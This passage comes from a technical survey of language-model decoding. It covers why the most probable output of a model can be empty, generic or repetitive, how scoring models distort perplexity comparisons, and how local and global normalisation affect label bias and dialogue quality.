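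*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports less entropy per word in the output of Mistral and other models than in the Open American National Corpus, a collection of American English. Changing the temperature had little effect on its estimates, which is odd because a lower temperature directly reduces the entropy of each next token. The estimates may therefore be too coarse to be much use for studying decoding.

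Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that readers rated more predictable stories slightly higher. They collected ratings of 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at their default settings. Perplexity, measured with the base version of Llama-3-8B, had a correlation of −0.23 with ratings of how effective a story was and −0.21 with ratings of how well the writer had developed it. Readers gave human and model stories similar ratings for creativity (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5) and surprise (3.20 and 3.07).

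This is compatible with the likelihood trap. If all the stories were less probable than the turning point on Zhang and colleagues' curve, we would expect readers to prefer the more predictable ones. The correlations are also too weak for perplexity to be of much use in choosing between two stories.

### What else changes the measured perplexity

The choice of scoring model affects all these comparisons. If $g$ is the distribution of generated text and $q$ is the scorer, the difference in average surprisal between generated and human text is

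$$\big[H(g) - H(h)\big] + \big[D(g \,\|\, q) - D(h \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The first bracket is the real difference in entropy. The second depends on which kind of text the scorer predicts better. When a model scores its own pure samples, $D(g \,\|\, q)$ is zero, which gives the generated text an advantage. GPT-2's samples were more surprising than human text despite this advantage, which makes the result stronger. With a separate scorer, low perplexity for generated text can mean that the text has little variety, or only that it resembles the scorer's training data.

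*MAGA-Bench* (2026), a test set for detectors, shows that models give substantially lower perplexity to their own text than to text from other models. Whether the scorer is a base model or a chat model makes almost no difference. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) finds that three sizes of GPT-2 and two of the similar GPT-Neo all give generated text a lower perplexity than human text, and attributes this to overlap between the scorers' training data and that of newer models. This explanation is incomplete. Overlap can reduce $D(g \,\|\, q)$, but it should also reduce $D(h \,\|\, q)$, because those training sets consist largely of human writing.

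The same problem affects comparisons between types of model. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares scientific abstracts written by LLaMA, which generates from left to right, and by LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps. The perplexity of LLaDA's abstracts was closer to that of human text. This may be because a left-to-right scorer predicts LLaMA's text better, rather than because left-to-right generation makes text less human-like. Both models compute probabilities that sum to one at each position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local normalisation.

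Repetition also distorts averages, because a text that starts normally and then loops can have the same average as one that is moderately predictable throughout. GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites repeated words less than the originals did, so repetition is unlikely to explain the rewrites' lower surprisal.

The measured gap between human and generated text depends on length, because surprisal changes over the course of a text. In Cao and colleagues' data, human text became slightly more predictable as the context grew, while pure samples from base models became less so, so the gap is smaller at a limit of 200 tokens than at 1,000. Perplexities from different models are also hard to compare, because the models divide text into different tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and GPT-2 about 50,000. Longer tokens mean fewer steps per sentence and usually more surprisal per step, so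 a perplexity of 12 under one model is not equivalent to 12 under the other.

Finally, the scorer may have trained on the human text. Holtzman and colleagues avoided this by using held-out documents. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses perplexity to look for unexpected research. It scores abstracts published after Llama-3-8B's training cut-off and warns that earlier exposure would undermine the whole measure. The Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories in Cao and colleagues' experiments had been public for years, so the newer models had probably trained on some of them.

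Such exposure lowers the surprisal of human text. It would make the excess surprisal of base models' samples look larger than it is, although it would not explain why the samples' surprisal keeps rising with length. But if OPT-125M had trained on the Reuters articles, Cekini and colleagues would have underestimated the difference between the articles and GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites.

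## What a perfect model's most probable text would look like

GPT-2's pure samples are more surprising than human text, so its probabilities must be wrong somewhere. If further training corrected every error, the model would give each text exactly the probability with which people write it, and nobody could tell its samples from human writing. Its most probable text would still be unusually predictable, and might be generic or even empty.

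### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Ahmed and Singh's *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The odds are known exactly, so there is no model error. Heads is the likelier result on every toss, so the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row.

| | All heads | One particular sequence with 70 heads |
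|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Total surprisal (bits) | 51 | 88 |
| Perplexity per toss | 1.43 | 1.84 |

The all-heads sequence is about 110 billion times as probable as any one sequence with 70 heads. But about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences have exactly 70 heads, and their combined probability is nearly 9%.

The typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per toss is close to the entropy $H$:

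$$\left| \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{n} - H \right| < \epsilon$$

For this coin, $H$ is 0.88 bits. With a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.13 bits, the typical set for 100 tosses contains every sequence with 60 to 80 heads, and about 98% of sampled sequences fall in it. With 1,000 tosses and the same tolerance, fewer than one in a billion falls outside the typical set. The all-heads sequence is the most probable one, but it is not typical because its surprisal is only 0.51 bits per toss.

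Unlike coin tosses, each word depends on the ones before it. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Bell, Mudireddy and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for language models. As a generated text gets longer, its average surprisal per token converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions at each step. But those entropies depend on the text itself. A text stuck in a loop has low surprisal, but the entropy at each step is also low, so the two averages can still match.

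Any source that is not perfectly uniform has the same gap between its mode and its average sample, so the low perplexity of GPT-2's beam-search output does not by itself show that the model is defective.

The most probable text always has the lowest total surprisal, but it necessarily has the lowest perplexity only among texts of the same length. In Murray and Chiang's example, an empty translation was more probable than the correct one despite having a perplexity of about 24,000.

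Aboulalaâ claims that random draws almost never produce the mode and, separately, that the mode would make poor text anyway because predictable text carries little information. The coin example supports only the first claim. To judge the second, we need to know what kinds of text are probable.

### Bland wording without any mistakes

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida's thesis, gives an example in which the most probable sentence is generic even though neither the data nor the model contains an error. Every sentence has a name, a verb, an adjective and a noun, as in "Joe eats delicious toast". The word in each position is chosen independently from one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each.

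Suppose people write four-word sentences and choose each word independently. At each position, one common word has a probability of 1 in 10, and 90 rare words have a probability of 1 in 100 each. About 66% of sentences then contain four rare words, but any particular one of these has a probability of only 1 in 100 million. A search for the most probable sentence would always return the four common words, although people would write that sentence only once in 10,000 times.

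Whether this counts as a failure depends on the text's purpose. The thesis suggests that a translator of fiction would want more individual wording, while the most standard wording may suit technical documentation. In this example, the bland sentence also gets the best average BLEU score against a randomly chosen human sentence, so a search for probable text can score well on that measure.

### How rare bad outputs take over the mode

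Real training data also contains mistakes, and a perfect model of the data would reproduce them at the same rate. Yoshida and colleagues argue that very few mistakes are enough to spoil the mode. If $M$ equally probable bad outputs (the low-entropy distractors) share a probability of $\epsilon$, and $N$ equally probable good ones share the rest, a distractor is the mode when

$$\frac{\epsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \epsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

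Yoshida and colleagues set $M = 10$. For a short sentence with 20 valid translations, the most probable output is then a good one at noise rates up to 1/3. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which they suppose one could write in $2^{100}$ ways, the limit is only $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one abstract in a trillion were bad, exact search would always return a bad one, even though sampling would do so only once in a trillion times.

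The second threshold is so small partly because the calculation treats all the good abstracts as equally likely. A single unusually probable abstract would raise it. Real outputs can be uneven. In an example from the thesis, Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, and 18 of the answers began with "Upon".

Other kinds of noise harm samples but not the mode. Suppose all good 100-word stories are equally probable, and each word then has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A sample contains ten mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. (Yoshida and colleagues give the chance of no mistakes as $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance of misspelling every word.) The mode contains no mistakes, because the correct spelling of a word is always more probable than any particular wrong one.

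The same mathematics applies here as to the bland sentence. In both cases, search avoids whatever is individually improbable, which helps with typos but also excludes interesting words. According to the thesis, the model's probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two.

Noise of this kind can also add very little to the training loss. Ahmed and Singh cite a bound that allows a model with a very small average error per token to have a large error in its entropy. For example, a model might match human text except that 1% of the time it writes 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If human text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, the model's entropy is too high by about 126 bits per text. But a whole human text has at most 0.015 bits more surprisal under this model than under a perfect one. The random texts are all equally probable, so they don't change which text is the mode, even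 though one sample in a hundred is gibberish.

### How much noise training data contains

The thesis looks for distractors in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings often used to train translation systems. In about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs, the English side is empty although the German side has text. Since 0.0039 is about $2^{-8}$, the empty output would be the most probable one for any sentence with more than about 256 equally good translations (eight choices between two equally good wordings produce that many). This assumes that the noise is equally common for all sentences, but half of the affected German texts have 35 characters or fewer, so the rate may be much lower for long sentences.

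An empty output could be the most probable one even if its probability were low. The thesis considers a German sentence whose good English translations have up to 500 characters. If the wording involved just one two-way choice every 25 characters, the empty output would need a probability below 1 in a million to be less probable than each individual good translation.

One could try to fix this by deleting the empty pairs before training. A model that still gives the empty output some probability would then be wrong about its training data, as the thesis concedes. However, Europarl also contains translations that break off early. One renders "Und der Liedtext geht weiter:" ("And the lyrics continue:") as just "And". A model trained on these may reasonably infer that a translation can stop at any point, including before the first word.

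Copies of the source sentence are another distractor. If 1% of the training translations are copies, a perfect model's most probable output is a copy whenever the source sentence has more than 99 equally probable good translations. The thesis cites a 2018 experiment by Ott and colleagues in which adding 1% of copies to the training data lowered the BLEU score by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20.

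Repetitive text could become the mode in the same way. Suppose one web page in a trillion continued by repeating the same token 200 times. That continuation would have a surprisal of about 40 bits, compared with about 726 for 200 tokens of human text under GPT-2, so a perfect model would rank it far above a typical human continuation. Some less typical but sensible text might still rank above the repetition.

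### The most probable outputs of five models

Yoshida and colleagues tested real models by extending Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to models with 7 billion parameters. They searched MarianMT, a Chinese–English translation system, and a small GPT-2 model that they had trained further to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. They also used 1,000 instructions to search Meta's LLaMA-7B and two versions that other researchers had trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean probability of an empty output.

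| Model | Inputs whose mode is empty | Probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

As the distractor argument predicts, an output that sampling would almost never produce can be the mode for most inputs. For MarianMT, the probability of an empty output fell slightly as the source sentence grew longer, but the empty output was the mode more often, presumably because the probability of any one good translation fell much faster.

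Whether the mode was empty also depended on how open-ended the prompt was. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, whereas the prompts with empty modes for Alpaca and Guanaco were mostly open-ended. Some non-empty modes were also bad. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's often copied part of it, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts.

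These searches do not show that perfect models would have the same modes. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the empty story endings to model error, because the story data is much cleaner than translation data. They suspect that the extra training did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

MarianMT's training also pushed its probabilities away from those in its data. It used label smoothing, which treats the next token as a random one 10% of the time. A model that learns this perfectly gives no token a probability much above 0.9. Even with clean data and a probability of 0.9 for every token, a translation of 88 or more tokens is less probable than an empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

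### What lies beneath the empty outputs

If distractors merely hide good text, removing them should reveal it. Yoshida and colleagues therefore searched for the most probable output of an exact length. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, MarianMT gave these results:

| Required length in tokens | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 |
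| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The empty output is only about five times as probable as the twelve-token translation. Yoshida and colleagues found that modes of a fixed length were nearly always fluent and relevant, in translation and story endings, if the length was sufficient. A poorly chosen length could still produce flawed text. An eight-token translation about missing bodies read "The remains of eight victims remained", and a twelve-token version of "Now I'm your family" had a hash sign at each end.

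They limited these searches to 12 tokens because longer ones took too much computation. Many translations have 30 tokens or more, and 12 tokens leave little room for the loops that beam search produces in stories and articles. The thesis raises the possibility that the most probable 20,000-token translation of the thesis is one word repeated 20,000 times. Stahlberg and Byrne's results at the length of the human translation are reassuring for longer sentences, but they cover only translation.

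### Searching for the best output of a chosen kind

Length is one attribute that a search can hold fixed. The thesis explains the general idea with a television feed that has static on every frame and goes black for one frame in every 1,000. Sampling the next frame reproduces the static. Searching for the most probable frame removes the static, but returns a black screen if there are more than about 1,000 equally likely pictures. Restricting the search to frames that are not black avoids both problems.

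Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search. For an input $x$ and an attribute $A$ with the desired value $a$, it looks for

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid x, A(y) = a)$$

Exact search is too slow for most attributes, so they adapted beam search. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token, given that the finished text will have the attribute:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \, \frac{p(a \mid y_{\le t})}{p(a \mid y_{<t})}$$

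When we multiply these probabilities over all the steps so far, the denominator at each step cancels the numerator of the step before. Apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, the score of an unfinished text is

$$\log p(y_{\le t}) + \log p(a \mid y_{\le t})$$

The first term is the ordinary beam-search score. The second is the probability that the unfinished text will end up with the attribute, which a separate classifier estimates.

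In translation, Yoshida and colleagues used the classifier to steer the search towards a target length and compared it with an ordinary beam search forced to stop at that length. With a beam width of 5 and the human translation's length as the target, the steered search found the more probable output 62.5% of the time. For one sentence, the ordinary search stopped at 'Andrada said: "It's raining that doesn't'. The steered search produced 'Andrada said: "It does not help improve the situation."', which was about 9,000 times as probable under the model and also a better translation. In cases like this, the output is bad because the ordinary search missed a more probable one, not because the model assigns bad text a higher probability.

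They then applied the method to LLaMA-7B, without training it to follow instructions. Human raters preferred the steered output for 55.0% of 248 instructions and ordinary beam search for 30.5%, with the rest tied. This is weaker evidence that the most probable text is good once the distractors are excluded. The classifier learned from the scores of a reward model, a system that predicts which replies people will prefer, and those scores put 82% of the training outputs in the "bad" class. The search may therefore have steered towards especially good replies instead of merely avoiding broken ones, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge.

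The method also requires someone to decide which outputs to exclude. According to the thesis, a joke or an insult in reply to a Reddit comment is a good output if the aim is to imitate Reddit users and a bad one if the aim is to help. "I don't know" is a similar case because people do write it, and excluding it might just make the next most generic reply the most probable. In the four-word example there is nothing to exclude, because the bland sentence is as correct as the others.

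### Whether the mode says anything about the model

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), Eikema and Aziz argue that researchers should not judge a translation model by its mode, which is the output that MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding searches for. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 pure samples for each sentence. On sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered on average between 16% and 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. On Sinhala and Nepali text from other sources, they covered less than 1%.

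Among 1,000 samples per held-out sentence, the empty translation appeared at least once for 7% to 29% of sentences, and usually only once. The samples were similar to human translations in length and mostly in word choice and order. Beam-search outputs were usually too short and differed more from the training data. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the models had learned the data fairly well, and that the mode is so improbable that it is "essentially arbitrary". They recommend using the whole distribution to choose a translation.

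Matching these statistics does not make a single sample a good translation. On METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation, samples averaged 25.9 on held-out sentences, while beam search averaged 29.4. On the other test sets, samples averaged 22.4 and beam search 28.6.

*Making the Most of your Model* agrees that the way to find out whether a model has learned its data is to draw samples and measure them, but disagrees about why modes are bad. Modes of a fixed length also have very low probability, yet they are usually good, so low probability cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern of failures supports this view. If the mode were arbitrary, it should fail in different ways for different inputs, but MarianMT's mode was empty for more than half of its input sentences, a regularity that distractors explain.

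The thesis proposes an "oracle criterion" that a decoding method should produce good text when applied to a perfect model of the training data. Even with better training, searching for the most probable text would fail this test if the data contains distractors, and pure sampling would fail it if the data contains many typos.

Eikema has since offered a different explanation in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (2024). A useful model has to handle contexts it has never encountered, and Eikema argues that this spreads its probability over many outputs and leads to bad modes. On this account, good modes are possible but unlikely. The explanation is compatible with distractors, because a bad output needs less probability to outrank the good ones when the model spreads its probability thinly over them. Eikema thinks none of the existing explanations is complete.

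## When local normalisation is at fault and what global normalisation changes

Distractors and bland wording can make the mode, the most probable text, a poor one even when the model is perfect. Two models of the same distribution also have the same mode, whether they normalise scores locally or globally. Global normalisation can therefore help only if it changes the distribution the model learns, ranks texts by something other than log-probability, or changes which texts an inexact search finds.

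### One distribution in two forms

Suppose a global model gives each complete text a non-negative score, and the scores have a finite total. Let $Z(u)$ be the total score of all the texts that begin with the prefix $u$. A local model can reproduce the same distribution by giving the next token $v$ the probability

$$p(v \mid u) = \frac{Z(uv)}{Z(u)}$$

In the product over a whole text, each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step. This leaves the text's score divided by the total score of all texts, which is its probability under the global model.

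Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, express the same conversion in logits. If the global model adds up a score $r$ for each token, the matching local model has the logits

$$q(u, v) = r(u, v) + V(uv), \qquad V(u) = \log \sum_{v} \exp q(u, v)$$

The added term $V(uv)$ is the logarithm of the total score of all possible continuations, and it is zero after the end token. The grammar conversion that Smith and Johnson describe corrects rule weights in the same way.

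This term can offset the probability a text loses when a word has many possible continuations. Suppose the only possible texts are "thank you" and "Mr" followed by one of 512 surnames, and a global model scores all 513 equally. In the matching local model, each surname has a probability of 1/512 after "Mr", while "you" is certain after "thank". But "Mr" has a probability of 512/513, because its logit includes the logarithm of 512, the number of its completions. Every text therefore has a probability of 1/513. A local model without the extra term would give "Mr" and "thank" 1/2 each, making "thank you" 512 times as probable as any text with a surname.

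Ordinary training supplies the missing information, because a model can learn how often people write "Mr" without adding up the surnames. Blondel and colleagues prove that global and local models trained to minimise average surprisal have the same minimum loss if both are flexible enough to fit the data perfectly. They tested this with vocabularies and texts small enough that they could compute the global partition function exactly. A global model with access to the whole text and a local model with access only to the prefix reached the same loss, and their loss curves were close throughout training.

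Real models have limited capacity, and the local model may have the harder task. As Blondel and colleagues point out, its logits have to reflect the total score of all possible continuations, estimated from the prefix alone. They also prove that if no logit is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the divergence between the two distributions is at most $2T\varepsilon$ for texts of up to $T$ tokens. With errors of up to 0.01 and 500 tokens, that limit is about 14 bits, so small errors could add up to a large divergence over a long text.

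Two models of the same distribution can also behave differently under beam search, because a global model can divide a text's score among its tokens in many ways. In the toy model from the start, greedy search picks "door" and misses the mode, "letter from", which has a probability of 0.20. A global model could instead give "letter" a score of 0.20 and "from" a score of 1, and give "door" 0.15 and "and" 1, with the other continuations adjusted to match. Every text would keep its probability, but greedy search would find "letter from". This kind of change prevents search errors, but it cannot solve the stock-reply problem, because the stock reply is already the mode.

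### Totals that are hard to compute

Prefix frequencies are less useful when the finished text must satisfy a new rule. A common shortcut is to remove at each step the tokens that would break the rule, then renormalise the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows the effect of this shortcut with a model that writes three random bits, under the rule that exactly one must be 1.

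| Valid text | Correct probability | After renormalising each step |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both first digits are allowed, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. But 0 has two valid completions and 1 has only one, which receives the full 1/2. The correct probabilities for the first digit are 2/3 for 0 and 1/3 for 1. With twenty bits, the text that begins with 1 would have a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/20. This is a very simple form of label bias, and it affects sampling as well as search. The original model is accurate, and the error comes entirely from renormalising without counting the valid completions.

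Counting them can be extremely hard. Pachet and Roy prove that computing the probability that a text will end at an exact length is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. In the model from their earlier proof, the probability of stopping right after the $m$ random bits is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$, so computing it would reveal the number of solutions. They suggest that this difficulty may be why language models often miss a required metre by one syllable. The proof concerns the worst case, but exact methods work for models with a small, fixed set of states, such as the CRFs used for labelling.

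Some distributions have this problem even without an added rule. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, study texts that are easy to score as a whole but whose next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. For example, each text might consist of a logical formula followed by values that satisfy it. Checking a finished text is easy, but to write the first value correctly, a model needs to know whether any solution begins with that value.

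Lin and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a local model's size must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text even to give positive probability to all the valid texts of this kind and no others. This holds whatever the model's training data. The result is consistent with that of Blondel and colleagues, who show that a suitable network exists for a given maximum length but not that its size stays manageable as the length grows.

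Changing the type of model changes which computation is hard. A global model can score these texts quickly but not generate them quickly. Lin and colleagues also consider models with hidden intermediate steps, which can generate a text quickly but not compute its probability quickly, because that requires summing over all possible hidden steps. A reasoning model that works through a problem before answering is similar. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), a paper on planning with diffusion models, notes that local models can compute more if they write out enough reasoning steps.

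Lin and colleagues' result does not imply that decoding will favour generic text. A model that cannot compute the total for a prefix may overestimate or underestimate it, and only underestimates put prefixes with many completions at a disadvantage. The result also does not show that a stock reply to a greeting involves any hard computation.

### Three sentences about tea

A model may also misjudge a prefix because it has too little data. In Ou's example of label bias in a language model, the training sentences are "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and the ungrammatical "Alice like tea". The model should give the new sentence "Alice likes tea" a higher probability than the new sentence "Tom like tea", since "likes" is more common than "like" in the training data.

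The local model in the example is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. It has never encountered "Alice likes" or "Tom like", so Ou assigns both the same small probability $\varepsilon$. "Tea" is certain after either verb, and the two sentences tie:

$$p(\text{Alice likes tea}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \times \varepsilon \times 1 = p(\text{Tom like tea})$$

The global model adds up a weight for each name, each pair of neighbouring words from the training data, and the final "tea". It gives "Alice likes tea" a log-probability of −7.06 and "Tom like tea" −7.79, which makes the first about twice as probable. Ou attributes the local model's tie between the two sentences to local normalisation, because that model gives "tea" a probability of 1 even after the wrong verb.

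But a bigram model can produce the global model's ranking too. It only has to give "likes" a probability of about 0.0026 after "Alice", and "like" about 0.0012 after "Tom". A standard smoothing method would give almost the same result. It reserves a little probability for unseen pairs and divides it according to how common each second word is overall. "Likes" occurs twice in the training data and "like" once, so the first sentence again becomes twice as probable. The tie comes from Ou's decision to give every unseen pair the same $\varepsilon$.

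The global model's scores also depend on how its training ended. A third of the training sentences begin with "Alice", and a third begin with "Alice like". A model that matched both frequencies exactly would have no probability left for "Alice likes". Exact maximum-likelihood training would therefore give both test sentences a probability of zero, so the reported scores must come from stopping training before it reached that solution or from some limit on the weights.

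The example is therefore about estimation. The global model shares information between sentences through its weight for "likes tea", which is larger than its weight for "like tea", whereas Ou's bigram model shares no information between unseen pairs. Ou describes the global model as "smoothed more correctly" and says that the harm from label bias depends on the data and the model. Neural language models share information between words through their parameters, so the tie need not occur in them.

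### Training through beam search

Even when a locally and a globally normalised model can both represent the right distribution, one may be easier to train. The usual method trains a model to continue human-written prefixes, but when generating text the model continues its own output. Ou calls this mismatch exposure bias and distinguishes it from label bias because it comes from the training method rather than the model's form. Search-aware training reduces the mismatch by running the decoder during training and adjusting the model's parameters to improve the decoder's output.

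In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick used search-aware training on both local and global models. Ordinary beam search abruptly keeps or drops candidates, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation that lets the parameters be adjusted gradually. The local models used log-probabilities as scores, and the global models used unnormalised scores.

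A normally trained translation model scored 27.62 BLEU with beam search, but only 4.30 when the search used its raw logits. Local training does not constrain the overall level of the logits at each step, so raw scores from different prefixes are not comparable. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a second set of starting models for the global models, adding a penalty on the square of the logarithm of the local partition function. This self-normalisation keeps the partition function near one, so the raw scores are already close to probabilities. The resulting translation model scored 26.63, about one point lower than the normally trained model.

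They tested the models on German–English translation and on detailed grammatical tagging with 1,284 tags. For tagging, one version had access only to the words so far and the other to the whole sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent for tagging and BLEU for translation, all with beam search.

| Starting model | Further training | Tagging, words so far | Tagging, whole sentence | Translation |
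|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 77.76 | 93.29 | 27.62 |
| Ordinary | Local | 83.90 | 93.76 | 29.28 |
| Ordinary | Global | 83.93 | 93.73 | 26.24 |
| Self-normalised | None | 73.83 | 91.94 | 26.63 |
| Self-normalised | Local | 83.35 | 92.78 | 27.71 |
| Self-normalised | Global | 85.50 | 92.63 | 29.27 |

With partial input, where the theorem about label bias applies, the best globally normalised tagger reached 85.50%, and the locally normalised tagger initialised the same way reached 83.35%. When both were initialised from ordinary models, they scored about the same. Most of the improvement came from search-aware training, which raised the self-normalised model by 9.5 points before global normalisation added another 2.2. Access to the whole sentence helped more than either, and it removed the advantage of global normalisation.

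In translation, the result depended on the starting model. Global training beat local training by 1.56 BLEU when both started from the self-normalised model, but lost by 3.04 when both started from the ordinary one. With the best start for each, the two scored 29.27 and 29.28, which is almost no difference. Goyal and colleagues conclude that global models are more effective when the search is inexact and the output space is large, but that holds only if both models start from the self-normalised version, which suits the global model better.

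Goyal and colleagues compared the two models in more detail, also from the self-normalised start. On the development set, the global model's translations were 96% as long as the human ones, compared with 92% for the local model's. The global model's lead was 0.86 BLEU for source sentences of up to 20 words and 1.21 for those over 40. These results would be expected if the global model were less likely to end a translation too early, but the paper does not report these figures for the stronger local model.

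### Dialogue before and after global training

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test on an open-ended task. They trained a model on more than 10 million turns of Reddit conversation and then on ConvAI2, a cleaner set of small-talk dialogues. The model received the last two turns and wrote a reply.

Wang and colleagues first compared the perplexity of the dialogue model's beam-search replies with that of human replies. Under a small GPT-2 model without access to the conversation, the beam-search replies clustered at low perplexities, while the human replies were spread widely, with a long tail of high values. Under the dialogue model itself, the beam-search replies had extremely low perplexity on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly model error, since a better search would find even more predictable replies. That is right in the broad sense of "model error",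 but as with GPT-2's beam-search output, the result does not establish that the probabilities are wrong.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues took the 50 sentences from the training data with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, such as "Can you tell me a little about yourself?", and had the model rank them together with the human reply to each message. The human reply had a mean rank of 44.7 out of 51, close to last. They give 25.5 as the mean rank for random ordering, but with 51 candidates it would be 26.

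They treat a poor rank as a measure of label bias, reasoning that stock sentences chosen without reference to the conversation are unlikely to suit it. But many of these sentences suit almost any small talk, and even an accurate model may rank a common one above a rarer specific reply. The test therefore measures how far a model's ranking departs from what a reader would want, but it does not separate label bias from the normal effect of many competing replies.

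To reduce the problem, Wang and colleagues added a loss on whole replies to the usual loss on single tokens. For each message, they ran beam search to obtain a set $B$ of high-scoring replies and trained the model to score the human reply $y$ above them:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\log \frac{\exp s(y)}{\exp s(y) + \sum_{y' \in B} \exp s(y')}$$

The global partition function is impossible to compute here, so it is approximated by summing over only the few replies in the beam. The total loss is the token loss plus five times the loss that uses this approximation.

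For the score $s$, they tried the average log-probability per token, which remains locally normalised, and the average logit, which is not. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so training can raise or lower a reply's logit score without altering its token probabilities.

The table compares the two versions with the original model. "Distinct three-word runs" is the number of different three-word runs divided by the total number, so higher values mean more varied replies. Two people rated 200 replies from each source for how specific and how sensible they were, on a scale of 0 to 2. The generated replies come from diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and encourages the groups to differ.

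| | Token loss only | Log-probability version | Logit version | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of human replies | 19.69 | 21.06 | 20.16 | |
| BLEU | 3.97 | 3.16 | 2.43 | |
| Distinct three-word runs | 11.86% | 23.37% | 27.98% | 60.67% |
| Mean rank of human reply | 44.7 | 43.9 | 35.1 | |
| Specificity | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| Sensibleness | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| Average rating | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 1.53 |

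The logit version was better on every measure except perplexity and BLEU. In response to a question about what it was doing today, the original model generated "I'm doing well. How are you?", while the logit version generated a reply about shopping and "enjoying a good steak". The lower BLEU is weak evidence against the logit version, since a generic reply is more likely to share words with whatever the human wrote. In another conversation, though, both models generated "What do you do for a living?", and the logit version still ranked the human reply well below chance.

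### Why the replies improved

Unlike the original model, the logit version learned from comparisons with its own beam-search output, and its reply score is not locally normalised. The log-probability version has only the first change, so it can serve as a partial control.

Although its score remained locally normalised, the log-probability version nearly doubled distinct three-word runs, achieving 71% of the gain on that measure. It achieved only 30% of the gain in the average rating and 8% of the gain in the ranking test. Training against beam-search output therefore explains most of the added variety, but most of the improvement in ratings and ranking appeared only with the logits.

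Even that part of the improvement may not come from global normalisation itself. With an exact partition function, the sequence loss would be lowest when each reply's probability matched how often people write it. In the stock-reply example, the global model would therefore learn the same 53-to-1 preference for the stock reply.

Comparing the human reply only with beam-search output gives a different result. Suppose the competing replies were independent draws from a distribution $b$, and people wrote replies with distribution $h$. The loss would then be lowest when

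$$s(y) = \log \frac{h(y)}{b(y)} + \text{constant}$$

since this ratio is the best evidence of which candidate a person wrote. If $b$ gave the stock reply 90% of the time, compared with 5% for people, and divided the other 10% among the 1,000 specific replies, the stock reply's ratio would be 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. Each specific reply's would be 0.00095/0.0001, or 9.5. The specific replies would now score about 170 times as high, because the loss penalises whatever beam search produces more often than people do.

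The formula is only a guide to Wang and colleagues' experiment, because their beam outputs are not independent draws and change as the model learns. But it suggests that their rough approximation of the partition function was useful. They think the approximation's inaccuracy may be a major reason their model still favours generic replies, but by the calculation above, using the exact partition function could make that preference stronger.

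The perplexities fit this reading. If global training had worked by correcting the token probabilities, the perplexity of human replies should have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 19.69 to 20.16. Using logits allowed the model to keep nearly the same probabilities while learning a second score for ranking whole replies. In the other version, the log-probabilities had to both predict tokens and rank replies. Wang and colleagues note that the two losses may compete there, which could explain that version's higher perplexity and weaker ranking.

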